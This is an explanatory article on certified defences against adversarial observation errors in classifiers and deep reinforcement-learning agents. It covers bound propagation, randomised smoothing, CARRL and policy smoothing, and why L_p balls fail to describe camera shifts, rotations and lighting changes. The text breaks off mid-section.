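# Certified defences against observation errors that are not L_p balls, in supervised learning and deep reinforcement learning

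## What does a certified defence prove, and how is the proof computed?

A certified defence is a machine-learning model with a proof that limits how much its output can change when its input is altered to any other input in a stated set, called the perturbation set. For an image classifier, the proof usually shows that the predicted class stays the same. For a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, the proof may concern the action it picks at one moment or the reward it collects over a whole run. Most proofs in the literature take the perturbation set to be an L_p ball, which contains every input whose difference from the original, measured in one of a family of standard ways, is within a fixed size. Errors caused by a tilted camera, dimmer light or a sticker on a road sign have a different shape and need their own certificates,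 though these still use many of the methods developed for L_p balls.

Interest in these proofs grew out of adversarial examples. An attacker can usually alter a correctly classified image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the neural network assigns it to another class. The most successful practical response has been adversarial training, in which the developer searches for damaging perturbations during training and adds the perturbed inputs to the training data. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input step by step in the direction that raises the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted set. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that resisting such a search shows only that a specific attack failed to find a damaging perturbation. Stronger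 attacks later broke many of the published defences.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a small network using an image of a handwritten eight, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 PGD steps and 10 random restarts, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an image within the same limits that the network classified as a two.

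The limit of 0.1 per pixel defines an L_∞ ball. For a vector x with n coordinates, the L_p norm is (|x₁|^p + … + |xₙ|^p)^(1/p), and the ball of radius ε around an input x₀ contains every x for which the norm of x − x₀ is at most ε. With p = 1 the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, with p = 2 it is the straight-line distance, and as p goes to infinity it approaches the L_∞ norm, which is the largest change to any coordinate. In two dimensions these balls are a diamond, a circle and a square. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an L_2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each, according to Cohen and colleagues.

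Certifying a classifier at an input x₀ means solving or bounding a minimisation problem. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for a rival class. If the smallest margin over the perturbation set is above zero for every rival, no input in the set changes the prediction. An attack gives only an upper bound on this minimum, because any altered input it finds in the set has a margin at least as large as the smallest one. A certificate provides a provable lower bound. If that bound is positive for every rival, no attack within the set can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

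A verification method is sound if its answer "robust" is always correct. It is complete if, in addition, an adversarial example exists whenever it fails to certify. When a sound but incomplete method fails to certify, the user cannot tell whether the network is fragile or the bound is loose. For networks built from ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for an input z, exact verification is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find an algorithm that is fast in all cases. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, cite several hours for one exact check on a network with 300 hidden neurons. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest adversarial change in the L_1 norm, where n is the number of neurons. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in their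 survey *SoK*, call the resulting trade-off between scale and tightness the main obstacle to verification. Current verifiers reduce this trade-off by using fast incomplete bounds to prune a complete search.

Researchers report results as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers the stated perturbation set. No attack within that set can reduce the model's accuracy on those test inputs below this share. Each certificate applies to only one input, so a new input needs a new computation.

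### Passing bounds through the network

Bound propagation starts with bounds on the input and computes bounds on each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps one lower and one upper bound per neuron. Let μ be the vector of interval midpoints and r the vector of half-widths. A layer that computes Wx + b maps μ to Wμ + b and r to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

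Interval bounds are loose because they bound each neuron separately, even though all neurons depend on the same input. Linear bounds keep some of that dependence. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u.

- If l is at least 0, the neuron is active and its output equals z.
- If u is at most 0, the neuron is inactive and its output is 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided. The graph of the ReLU has a bend inside the interval, and two straight lines enclose it.

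For an undecided neuron, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line can be az for any slope a between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin, a method by Weng and colleagues, sets a to u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which sets a to 1 when u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. CROWN also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, using tangents and chords.

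To bound the output from below, the method replaces each undecided neuron with its lower line where the output increases with the neuron's value, and with its upper line where the output decreases. Repeating this layer by layer back to the input gives a linear function of the input that lies below the true output everywhere in the perturbation set. Over an L_p ball of radius ε, the minimum of this function is its value at the centre minus ε times the L_q norm of its coefficients, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The method uses the shape of the perturbation set only when it minimises or maximises a linear function over that set, so it can be adapted to sets other than balls.

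A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the gain. Its inputs are x₁ and x₂, its hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its margin is m = h₁ − h₂ + 1. At the input (2, 1), the neurons output 3 and 1, so the margin is 3. If each input can change by up to ε = 1, then x₁ lies between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 2.

The first neuron's value before the ReLU lies between 1 and 5, so the neuron is active. The second neuron's value before the ReLU lies between −1 and 3, so that neuron is undecided, and its output lies between 0 and 3. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂ and gives m ≥ 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which certifies nothing. But no single input produces both values, because h₁ equals 1 only at (1, 0) and h₂ equals 3 only at (3, 0).

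The linear method uses the upper line for h₂ because h₂ is subtracted in the margin. With l = −1 and u = 3, the line is 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1). Substituting it gives m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 1 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.25. This bound has a minimum of 0.5 over the square, at (1, 0), which is above zero, so the prediction is certified. The true minimum of the margin is 1.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 1 | Margin provably positive for ε below |
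|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Exact minimum | 1 | 1.5 |

The slope of the lower line doesn't affect these figures, but it matters when the same neuron has to be bounded in the other direction. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 gives an upper bound of 5.25 on the largest possible margin, while CROWN's slope of 1 gives 5, which is exact in this example. On real networks, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's and could certify networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute per input on one processor core.

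In experiments, training with a loose bound has given better certified results than training with tighter ones. Gowal and colleagues trained networks using the interval bound, which is crude, and found that training made it tight for those networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the share of test images that they could not verify as correct and robust fell from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, it fell only from 78.22% to 67.96%.

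Interval bounds are still in use. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes current training methods as mixtures of an interval bound, which overestimates the worst-case loss, and an attack, which underestimates it. The mixture is not a sound bound, but only the verifier that checks the finished network has to be sound.

### A certificate from random noise

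Randomised smoothing avoids the inside of the network altogether. Take any classifier f and define a new one, g, whose prediction at x is the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x. Cohen and colleagues proved that if f returns the top class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g's prediction stays the same for every change with L_2 norm below

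R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse.

The proof is a worst-case argument that uses only one fact about f, that it returns the top class with probability p on noisy copies of the input. Shifting the input by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Of all the classifiers with the same p, the one whose probability of returning the top class falls most after the shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability after the shift, which is the lowest possible for f, is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

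With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.32. The radius rises to about 0.58 at p = 0.99 and is zero at p = 0.5.

Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a neural network, so p has to come from sampling, and the guarantee therefore holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues' procedure draws 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often f returns that class. It uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound on the probability, which serves as p. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. An unlucky draw can put the bound above the true probability, which makes the radius too large, and the certificate may then be false. Cohen and colleagues set the confidence level so that the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each input. This chance comes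 only from sampling noise and doesn't depend on any assumption about what the attacker chooses.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies are assigned to the same class, the confidence bound is below 1, and at σ = 0.25 the largest radius that can be certified is about 0.95. A larger σ raises this limit, but the noise then hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, while ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as they raised σ to reach the larger radii. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute. A plain prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds, but at that sample size the model abstained on 12% of images. The theorem covers only the idealised g, so the sampled version can abstain even inside the certified radius, and an attacker can make this more common by pushing an input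 towards a near tie between two classes.

In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Deterministic certificates have since reached that scale by using Lipschitz constants. If a network's output can change by at most K times the L_2 size of a change in its input, then a two-class prediction with score f(x) is safe within radius |f(x)|/K. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but it is usually far too large to be useful unless the layers preserve lengths. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network from length-preserving matrices and spatial shifts, trained versions with one to two billion parameters, and improved on the certified accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1. Their certificate covers an L_2 ball, like that of Cohen and colleagues, but needs no sampling and has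 no failure probability.

Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian smoothing cannot certify any larger set containing the L_2 ball if the class probabilities are all that is known about f. Certifying a different perturbation set requires a different kind of randomness, such as random rotations instead of pixel noise.

### Agents that act on a wrong observation

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network or is derived from one. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode,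 a single run from start to finish. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward, usually discounted, that the agent can expect after taking that action there. An agent whose network estimates Q-values normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

An observation error changes the agent's input but not the actual state of the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are wrong, the car plans from the wrong location and may drive into a wall. The paper models such errors with a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary replaces the true state s with another state from a permitted set B(s). The policy acts on the replacement, but the next state and the reward still depend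 on s. B(s) is the perturbation set introduced earlier, now defined for every state the agent can visit.

Such errors can ruin a policy that is optimal without them. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which an adversary that misreports the state at every step reduces the best ordinary policy's total reward to zero. A policy that picks actions at random does not depend on the reports, so it still earns some reward. They also prove that, against the strongest adversary, there may be no policy that is best in every state.

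Bound propagation applies to a Q-network as readily as to a classifier, except that the ball must be centred on the observation because the agent does not know the true state. Under a fixed per-coordinate limit, the true state is within ε of the observation whenever the observation is within ε of the true state, so a lower bound over the ball also holds at the true state. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents CARRL, a method that chooses actions by these lower bounds. The paper also replaces the single radius ε with a separate limit for each coordinate, because pixels all share one scale but an agent's observation may combine positions, angles and joint torques, which have different units and measurement errors.

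## Which errors in an observation does an L_p ball fail to describe?

An L_p norm depends on how much each pixel changes, not on where the pixels are, so moving an object slightly can count as a larger change than removing it.

An image of 84 by 84 pixels, the size that many game-playing agents receive, is black except for a white line one pixel wide from top to bottom. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Moving the line one pixel to the right turns 84 white pixels black and 84 black pixels white, so 168 pixels change by 1. The L_∞ distance from the original image is 1 and the L_2 distance is √168, or about 13. Adding 0.1 to all 7,056 pixels of the original image instead (ignoring the cap at 1) gives an L_∞ distance of 0.1 and an L_2 distance of 0.1 × 84 = 8.4.

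| Change to the image | L_1 | L_2 | L_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line moves by 1 pixel | 168 | 13.0 | 1 |
| Line moves by 40 pixels | 168 | 13.0 | 1 |
| Line disappears | 84 | 9.2 | 1 |
| White square of 12 by 12 pixels appears on the black | 144 | 12.0 | 1 |
| Every pixel gains 0.1 | 705.6 | 8.4 | 0.1 |

Changing p doesn't solve the problem. Erasing the line changes half as many pixels as moving it, and each by the same amount, so any L_p ball around the original image that contains the image with the moved line also contains the blank image. A certificate over such a ball would prove that the network gives the same answer with or without the line. A correct network can't have this certificate if the right answer depends on whether the line is there.

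Smaller balls do not cover the movement. If the line moves by a fraction t of a pixel and the image is interpolated linearly, 168 pixels each change by t. An L_∞ ball of radius 15/255, which is large for experiments on agents, therefore covers movements of this line up to about 0.06 of a pixel.

An L_∞ ball of radius 0.1 around an image contains the image with every pixel brightened by 0.1, but it also contains every version in which some pixels gain 0.1 and others lose 0.1. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of 7,056 pixels, with half the weights at +1 and half at −1. Adding 0.1 to every pixel leaves the score unchanged, while the worst pattern in the ball lowers it by 705.6. A certificate for the whole ball would cover the brightness change, but certification may fail because of patterns that a change in lighting doesn't produce.

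### Sets defined by what can vary

A better perturbation set is based on what an attacker can change or what can vary in the physical world. The alternatives to L_p balls fall into five groups.

- A few transformation parameters, such as an angle, a shift or a brightness offset. The set has only as many dimensions as there are parameters, even when every pixel changes.
- The content of one region or channel, such as a sticker in a camera's view or the messages from one compromised sender. Values inside it can change without limit, and everything outside stays the same.
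- A movement of intensity between pixels, whose cost is the amount moved times the distance. Moving the white line costs 84 for one pixel and 3,360 for 40 pixels, so this measure separates two changes that every L_p norm treats as equal.
- A replacement of symbols, such as a synonym for a word in a robot's instructions. A word has no brightness-like value that could change slightly.
- A point in a learned set. A generative model turns a short list of numbers into an image, and the set contains the images for all lists within a small region.

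Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, define the first group precisely for images. For each pixel of the new image, the transformation finds the matching position in the original and interpolates a value p from the pixels around it. The new pixel is ψp + φ, where ψ sets the contrast and φ the brightness. They argue that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, so an L_p bound covering this change would be "vacuously loose". They also give each object its own parameters, because one transformation of the whole image can be too crude when, for example, two robot arms turn in different directions. They are more cautious about learned sets, since a generative model may fail to produce some images that a real camera would.

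### Failures of reinforcement-learning agents

Small natural changes to observations can severely degrade an agent's performance even when they aren't designed to exploit its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested agents trained on Atari games with a standard method based on Q-values. Korkmaz applied the same shift, rotation, blur or brightness change to every frame, chosen without access to the network, and measured the damage on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means the score drops to the game's minimum.

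In the game JamesBond, shifting the picture by one pixel caused average damage of 0.865 (standard error 0.140) over 10 runs. An attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the agent's action caused 0.451 (standard error 0.231). The standard errors are too large to be sure which does more damage, but the one-pixel shift clearly does serious harm. In BankHeist, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees caused damage of 0.997.

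Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with agents trained by two methods to resist L_p perturbations. SA-DDQN, from the paper that introduced state-adversarial decision processes, penalises a network if a perturbation in the ball can change its preferred action. RADIAL uses interval bounds on the Q-values. The changes had the same strengths as in the first experiment, and the results were mixed. In BankHeist, a one-pixel diagonal shift made the performance of all three kinds of agent collapse. Under blur, the SA-DDQN agent lost almost none of its performance (0.003), while the RADIAL and ordinary agents lost nearly all of theirs (0.985 and 0.983).

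Korkmaz's claim that L_p training makes agents less robust rests mainly on a second experiment, which varied the strength of each change. Brightness offsets between 3.1 and 20 made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but barely affected the ordinary agent's. L_p training helped against one natural change and hurt against another, so its effect on a given change has to be measured.

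*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts how often a perturbation changes an agent's action. The agent played the Atari game Freeway and used DP-DQN, a defence that cleans each observation with a diffusion model. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps.

| Perturbation of every frame | Actions changed | Average return |
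|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, L_∞ limit 15/255 | 3.2% | 29.0 |
| Shift by one pixel | 22.1% | 26.8 |
| Rotation by one degree | 26.9% | 27.2 |
| SHIFT, continuing from the true history | 22.8% | 21.8 |
| SHIFT, continuing from the false history | 51.4% | 10.6 |

The one-pixel shift changed about seven times as many actions as the PGD attack but lowered the return by only about two points more. Many of the changed actions evidently had little effect on the return, so a certificate that guarantees every action stays the same is stricter than the task requires.

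Sun and colleagues' SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model to generate a false but plausible next frame. The model has learned from unattacked play to predict each frame from the previous four frames and actions. At each generation step, the attack steers the frame towards one that makes the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network, trained to reproduce normal frames, steers it back towards a normal appearance. SHIFT can remove pedestrians from a driving scene when it continues from the true history. It can also continue from its own earlier frames, so that the agent sees a consistent but imaginary run.

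In AirSim, a driving simulator, the first version of the attack cut an ordinary agent's return from 40.3 to 9.8. An agent trained against L_p perturbations with SA-DQN, a close relative of SA-DDQN, had a return of 5.4 under the same attack.

This attacker is very strong, with access to the true state in real time, the policy and all its defences. The attack also shows a limit of any certificate. If the false frame looks exactly like an empty road, an agent that sees only that frame cannot tell whether a pedestrian is there, so it will either brake on empty roads or hit the pedestrian. A useful perturbation set must leave such frames out, unless the agent has other evidence, such as a second sensor.

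An agent's training method affects whether changes to the camera or changes to the scene harm its performance more. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks. An agent trained with the method PIE-G lost only modestly more performance as colour changes and moving backgrounds became harder, but far more as the camera's position, orientation and field of view changed more. Agents trained with two other methods, VRL3 and CURL, failed almost completely under colour and background changes but did better under camera changes.

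### Failures of policies that learn from demonstrations

Many current robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from reward. They choose actions from images, as reinforcement-learning agents do, but because they are trained differently, their failures are only indirect evidence about reinforcement-learning agents.

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GR00T N1.5 on four long household tasks in simulation, such as washing lettuce. GR00T N1.5 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. For each condition, they ran 80 matched pairs of episodes with the same scene, starting state and policy random seed, so that only the tested change differed. Without any change, the model succeeded in 59 of the 80 episodes.

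| Change | Successes out of 80 | Success became failure | Failure became success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cameras turned by up to 2° | 59 | 4 | 4 |
| Outside cameras turned by up to 6° | 44 | 21 | 6 |
| Outside cameras turned by up to 10° | 48 | 18 | 7 |
| Light at 80% | 58 | 7 | 6 |
| Light at 60% | 61 | 5 | 7 |
| Light at 40% | 57 | 10 | 8 |
| Weak blur | 44 | 22 | 7 |
| Medium blur | 18 | 44 | 3 |
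| Strong blur | 0 | 59 | 0 |

The 15 successes lost at 6° amount to a drop of 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 31.3). The wrist camera kept its normal view throughout. On a camera with a 60° field of view, a 6° turn would move the centre of an 84-pixel-wide image by about eight pixels, which would put the image far outside any L_p ball that a certificate could usefully cover.

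The light changes had no clear effect on the success rate, yet between 12 and 18 of the 80 pairs had different outcomes. An average can therefore stay level while individual episodes change, which matters because a certificate is a guarantee about each input. The evidence covers one policy and four tasks. Wang and colleagues also screened two other models but excluded them because they failed nearly all the unaltered episodes.

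Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, found a similar ranking with four other policies. In simulation, turning the head camera by up to 30° and the wrist camera by up to 15° reduced mean success by 11.5 to 30.5 points, while halving the brightness of the camera images reduced it by 0 to 9.3 points. On a real robot, with 80 attempts per policy, halving the brightness reduced success by 2.5 to 11.25 points.

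*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) reports the same pattern across fourteen robot policies. Changes in lighting and visual theme reduced performance comparatively little, while changes to the camera or to the position of objects consistently harmed it. Moving an object changes the state and is not an observation error, so a certificate that kept the action fixed would often be wrong.

Some tests found little or no damage. *RoboChallenge* (2025) reports a small check on one typical camera input, in which the outputs of vision-language-action models stayed largely the same after changes to the background and partial occlusion. The check did not measure task success. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports a more informative experiment, in which four imitation-learned policies controlled a real robot arm while the room light fell by a factor of 11.5. The front camera's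 automatic adjustment reduced this to a 3% change in mean brightness. The experiment detected no loss of success, although the data could not exclude a drop of 10 points.

The policies in that experiment never received dark images, so it provides little evidence about their robustness. It is still relevant to choosing a perturbation set for lighting, which has to describe the changes that remain after the camera corrects exposure and colour. Here those changes included a 19% darker wrist view and warmer colours in the front view.

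### Why L_p balls remain in use

L_p balls are mathematically simple, and bound propagation over them needs no model of the camera or the scene. They also make results easy to compare, because any two papers that certify CIFAR-10 images at an L_∞ radius of 8/255 use the same perturbation set. Papers on rotation may use different sets, depending on how they interpolate pixels and fill the empty corners.

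A ball is also the right description for some observations. If a robot's position sensor has a known maximum error in each coordinate, an L_∞ ball with a separate limit per coordinate contains exactly the possible readings. A ball fits pixel noise reasonably well too, and that noise can be severe. In *LIBERO-MAX*, the onset of sensor noise reduced the success rate of one policy, Fast-WAM, from 43.4% to 0.3%.

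A robust model should at least resist small L_p changes, though Korkmaz's results show that this is not enough. Structured sets will often need a small ball as well, because a computed rotation never exactly matches a real camera's picture. Adding a small L_∞ ball around each transformed image can cover this mismatch if its size has a known limit.

### The open question for reinforcement learning

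In the future directions of their paper on CARRL, Everett and colleagues call a precise description of the uncertainty the key factor in how well a robust method performs. They suggest studying "observational uncertainties beyond L_p balls" for certified defences in deep reinforcement learning, and cite two examples from supervised learning. In *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), the attacker controls the content of a region of the image. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019), the attacker moves intensity between pixels. Both papers present attacks, so they define sets of perturbations but do not show how to certify an agent against them.

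CARRL's experiment on the video game Pong used a set that is not an L_p ball. The uncertain quantity was the height of the game's ball on the screen, in whole pixels. For an error limit of k pixels, CARRL evaluated the network at all k + 1 possible positions, which gave the exact worst case for each action, and chose the action whose worst case was best. Checking every value is practical for one whole-number parameter with a small range, but an angle has infinitely many possible values. Even a grid of 100 values for each of three parameters would take a million evaluations per decision, and it would not cover the values in between.

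## What do existing certificates for reinforcement-learning agents guarantee?

Existing certificates for reinforcement-learning agents prove three different things.

- At a given observation, no perturbation in the set changes the agent's action.
- At a given observation, the agent's action is worse than the best action for the true state by at most a stated amount of Q-value.
- Over a whole episode, the agent's expected return stays above a stated floor, whatever an attacker does within a budget.

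An agent can compute the first two at each decision while it runs. The third usually comes from thousands of simulated episodes run before the agent is used. A lower bound on the return is weaker than a guarantee of physical safety. In a collision-avoidance task that Everett and colleagues used, an agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision, so an expected return of 0.9 still allows collisions in up to 8% of episodes.

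### Keeping every action the same

The paper that introduced state-adversarial decision processes certifies single actions, as Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) explain in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, its method checks whether any perturbation of a fixed size could change the action. If no such perturbation can change the action at any step of an episode, the return stays the same, because the agent starts in the same true state with or without the attack and takes the same action. Given the same random events in the environment, it then reaches the same next state, where the next certificate applies.

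This argument holds only until the first step without a certificate. After that, the attacked agent may enter states that the unattacked agent never visited, where no certificate covers its actions. If each step independently has a 99% chance of receiving a certificate, a 200-step episode has only a 13% chance of being certified at every step. A verifier could instead follow every possible action at each uncertified step, but 20 such steps with two possible actions each lead to about a million runs.

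CROP, a framework that Wu and colleagues published in 2022, includes a search of this kind. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) summarise the framework in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. To certify single actions, CROP averages the network's Q-values over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on the observation, which limits how fast they can change as the observation changes. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averaged Q-values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The top action stays the same for every L_2 perturbation smaller than (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)), by an argument like the one behind Cohen and colleagues' radius. With q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, this radius is about 0.03.

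CROP bounds the return in two ways. One samples whole noisy episodes and computes a statistical lower bound. The other searches through the action changes that perturbations could cause and gives a tighter bound that doesn't depend on sampling.

Action certificates also don't suit continuous actions such as acceleration, because almost any change to the observation alters the output a little. And they are stricter than many tasks require, as the Freeway results showed. Kumar and colleagues point out that in Pong, the agent's actions matter much more when the ball is close to its paddle and approaching than when it is far away.

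### Bounding the loss from one decision

If a classifier's prediction cannot be certified, a person can decide the case instead. An agent has to act at every step, so Everett and colleagues' CARRL uses the bounds to choose the agent's action at each observation. CARRL is added to a Q-network after training.

1. For each action, it uses Fast-Lin to compute a lower and an upper bound on the network's Q-value over the perturbation set around the observation.
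2. It takes the action with the highest lower bound.
3. It reports the largest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one. This is the certificate.

The certificate holds because the true state lies in the set. In that state, the best action's Q-value is at most the largest upper bound, and the chosen action's Q-value is at least its own lower bound. The loss from the chosen action is therefore at most the difference between these two bounds.

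As an example, a robot may go straight or turn, and another vehicle's position is uncertain.

| Action | Q-value at the observation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Turn | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An ordinary agent goes straight, whereas CARRL turns and certifies that the value of turning is at most 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 below that of the best action for the true state.

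The formula can overstate the loss. If the upper bound for going straight were 0.5, turning would be the best action in every possible true state, but the formula would still give 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 because the maximum includes the chosen action. Excluding that action from the maximum and replacing any negative result with zero gives a tighter bound that is still valid. A negative result also proves that the same action is best throughout the set, which is the first kind of guarantee.

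Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on cartpole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and its return is the number of steps before the pole falls, up to 200. The attack shifted each observed coordinate by 0.075, using a single gradient computation to estimate which direction would push the agent towards its worst action. The angle is measured in radians, so the attack changed it by about 4.3°, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12°.

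The ordinary agent's average return fell from 200 to 105 under this attack. With CARRL and a robustness radius of 0.1, the average was 200 again. The radius was larger than the size of the attack, so the certificates were valid for the network's Q-values. But they don't guarantee a return of 200, which was only measured against one attack.

A larger radius makes the agent more cautious, and on cartpole the return fell steeply at large radii. In the collision-avoidance task, where only the other vehicle's position was uncertain, the return dropped significantly for radii above about 0.2. With a radius of 2.0, the agent ran away and never reached its goal. Some of this caution comes from loose bounds. In one example with a large radius, the lowest Q-value found by dense sampling was 0.3, while the computed lower bound was 0.16. But for radii below 0.1, a slower, tighter bound led to the same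 action as the looser one at more than 99% of steps. Computing the bounds took CARRL 1.85 milliseconds per decision in this task, compared with 0.30 for the plain network.

### What the certificate assumes about the Q-function

CARRL's certificate applies to reward only if the network's Q-values are correct. Everett and colleagues assume that training has converged to the optimal Q-values. If the network is wrong by up to α, every lower bound falls by α and every upper bound rises by α. The chosen action stays the same, but the certified loss grows by 2α. Everett and colleagues call convergence a major open problem in deep learning, so α is normally unknown. Kumar and colleagues similarly criticise CARRL for essentially guaranteeing only the stability of the network's own estimates.

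Even correct Q-values would not give a useful lower bound on the return. An optimal Q-value is the future reward of an agent that acts optimally from the next step on, but a continued attack will cause further losses. The expected loss over an episode is the expected sum of the losses at each step, discounted like the rewards. Without discounting, a certified maximum loss of 0.4 at each of 200 steps therefore allows a total loss of 80, in a task where the return cannot exceed 1.

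A certificate with a finite radius also cannot cover every error when the noise has no fixed limit. For a sensor with Gaussian errors, Everett and colleagues suggest a radius of two standard deviations, which contains about 95% of the errors in one coordinate. If errors are independent from step to step, the chance that they all stay within this radius for 200 steps is less than one in a thousand.

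### A structured set in Pong

In Atari Pong, CARRL applies the same decision rule to errors in the position of the game's ball. The agent controls the right-hand paddle and receives the last four greyscale frames. The attacker finds the ball in each 210-by-160-pixel frame by its brightness and moves it down by up to 7 pixels, keeping it inside the playing area. An ordinary agent then puts its paddle too low and misses the ball.

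CARRL is given the kind of attack and checks all k + 1 ball positions within an assumed limit of k pixels, so it doesn't need bound propagation here. To generate these positions, it moves the observed ball up in the full-size frames, then shrinks each version to 84 by 84 pixels for the network. Intuitively, the paddle should go to the middle of the possible ball positions, where it has the best chance of at least touching the ball.

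Everett and colleagues ran 50 games for various combinations of attack size and k. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and the return is the difference between the two scores. Without the defence, the average return fell as the attack grew from 0 to 7 pixels. With it, the return generally rose with k until k was about equal to the attack size, then fell as the agent became too cautious. As in cartpole, these returns were measured, and the proof covers only the Q-values of single decisions.

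With k = 7 the set contains eight images. An L_∞ ball that contained them would also contain images without the game's ball, as in the example of the white line. The small set makes an exact calculation possible, but the guarantee holds only if the attacker chooses from that set. CARRL assumes that all four frames are shifted down by the same amount. If the attacker could shift each frame by a different amount, which would also distort the ball's apparent speed, there would be 8⁴ = 4,096 cases. If sideways and upward shifts of up to 7 pixels were also allowed, each frame would have 225 versions, and there would be about 2.6 billion combinations of four frames.

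### A floor on the return

Kumar and colleagues certify the return directly, so their guarantee allows individual actions to change. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each new observation, and the agent acts on the noisy version. A smoothed classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of its input, but this agent uses only one, so each decision takes no more computation than it would without smoothing.

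The attacker can alter every observation but has a single L_2 budget B for the whole episode. If δₜ is the perturbation at step t, then

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B.

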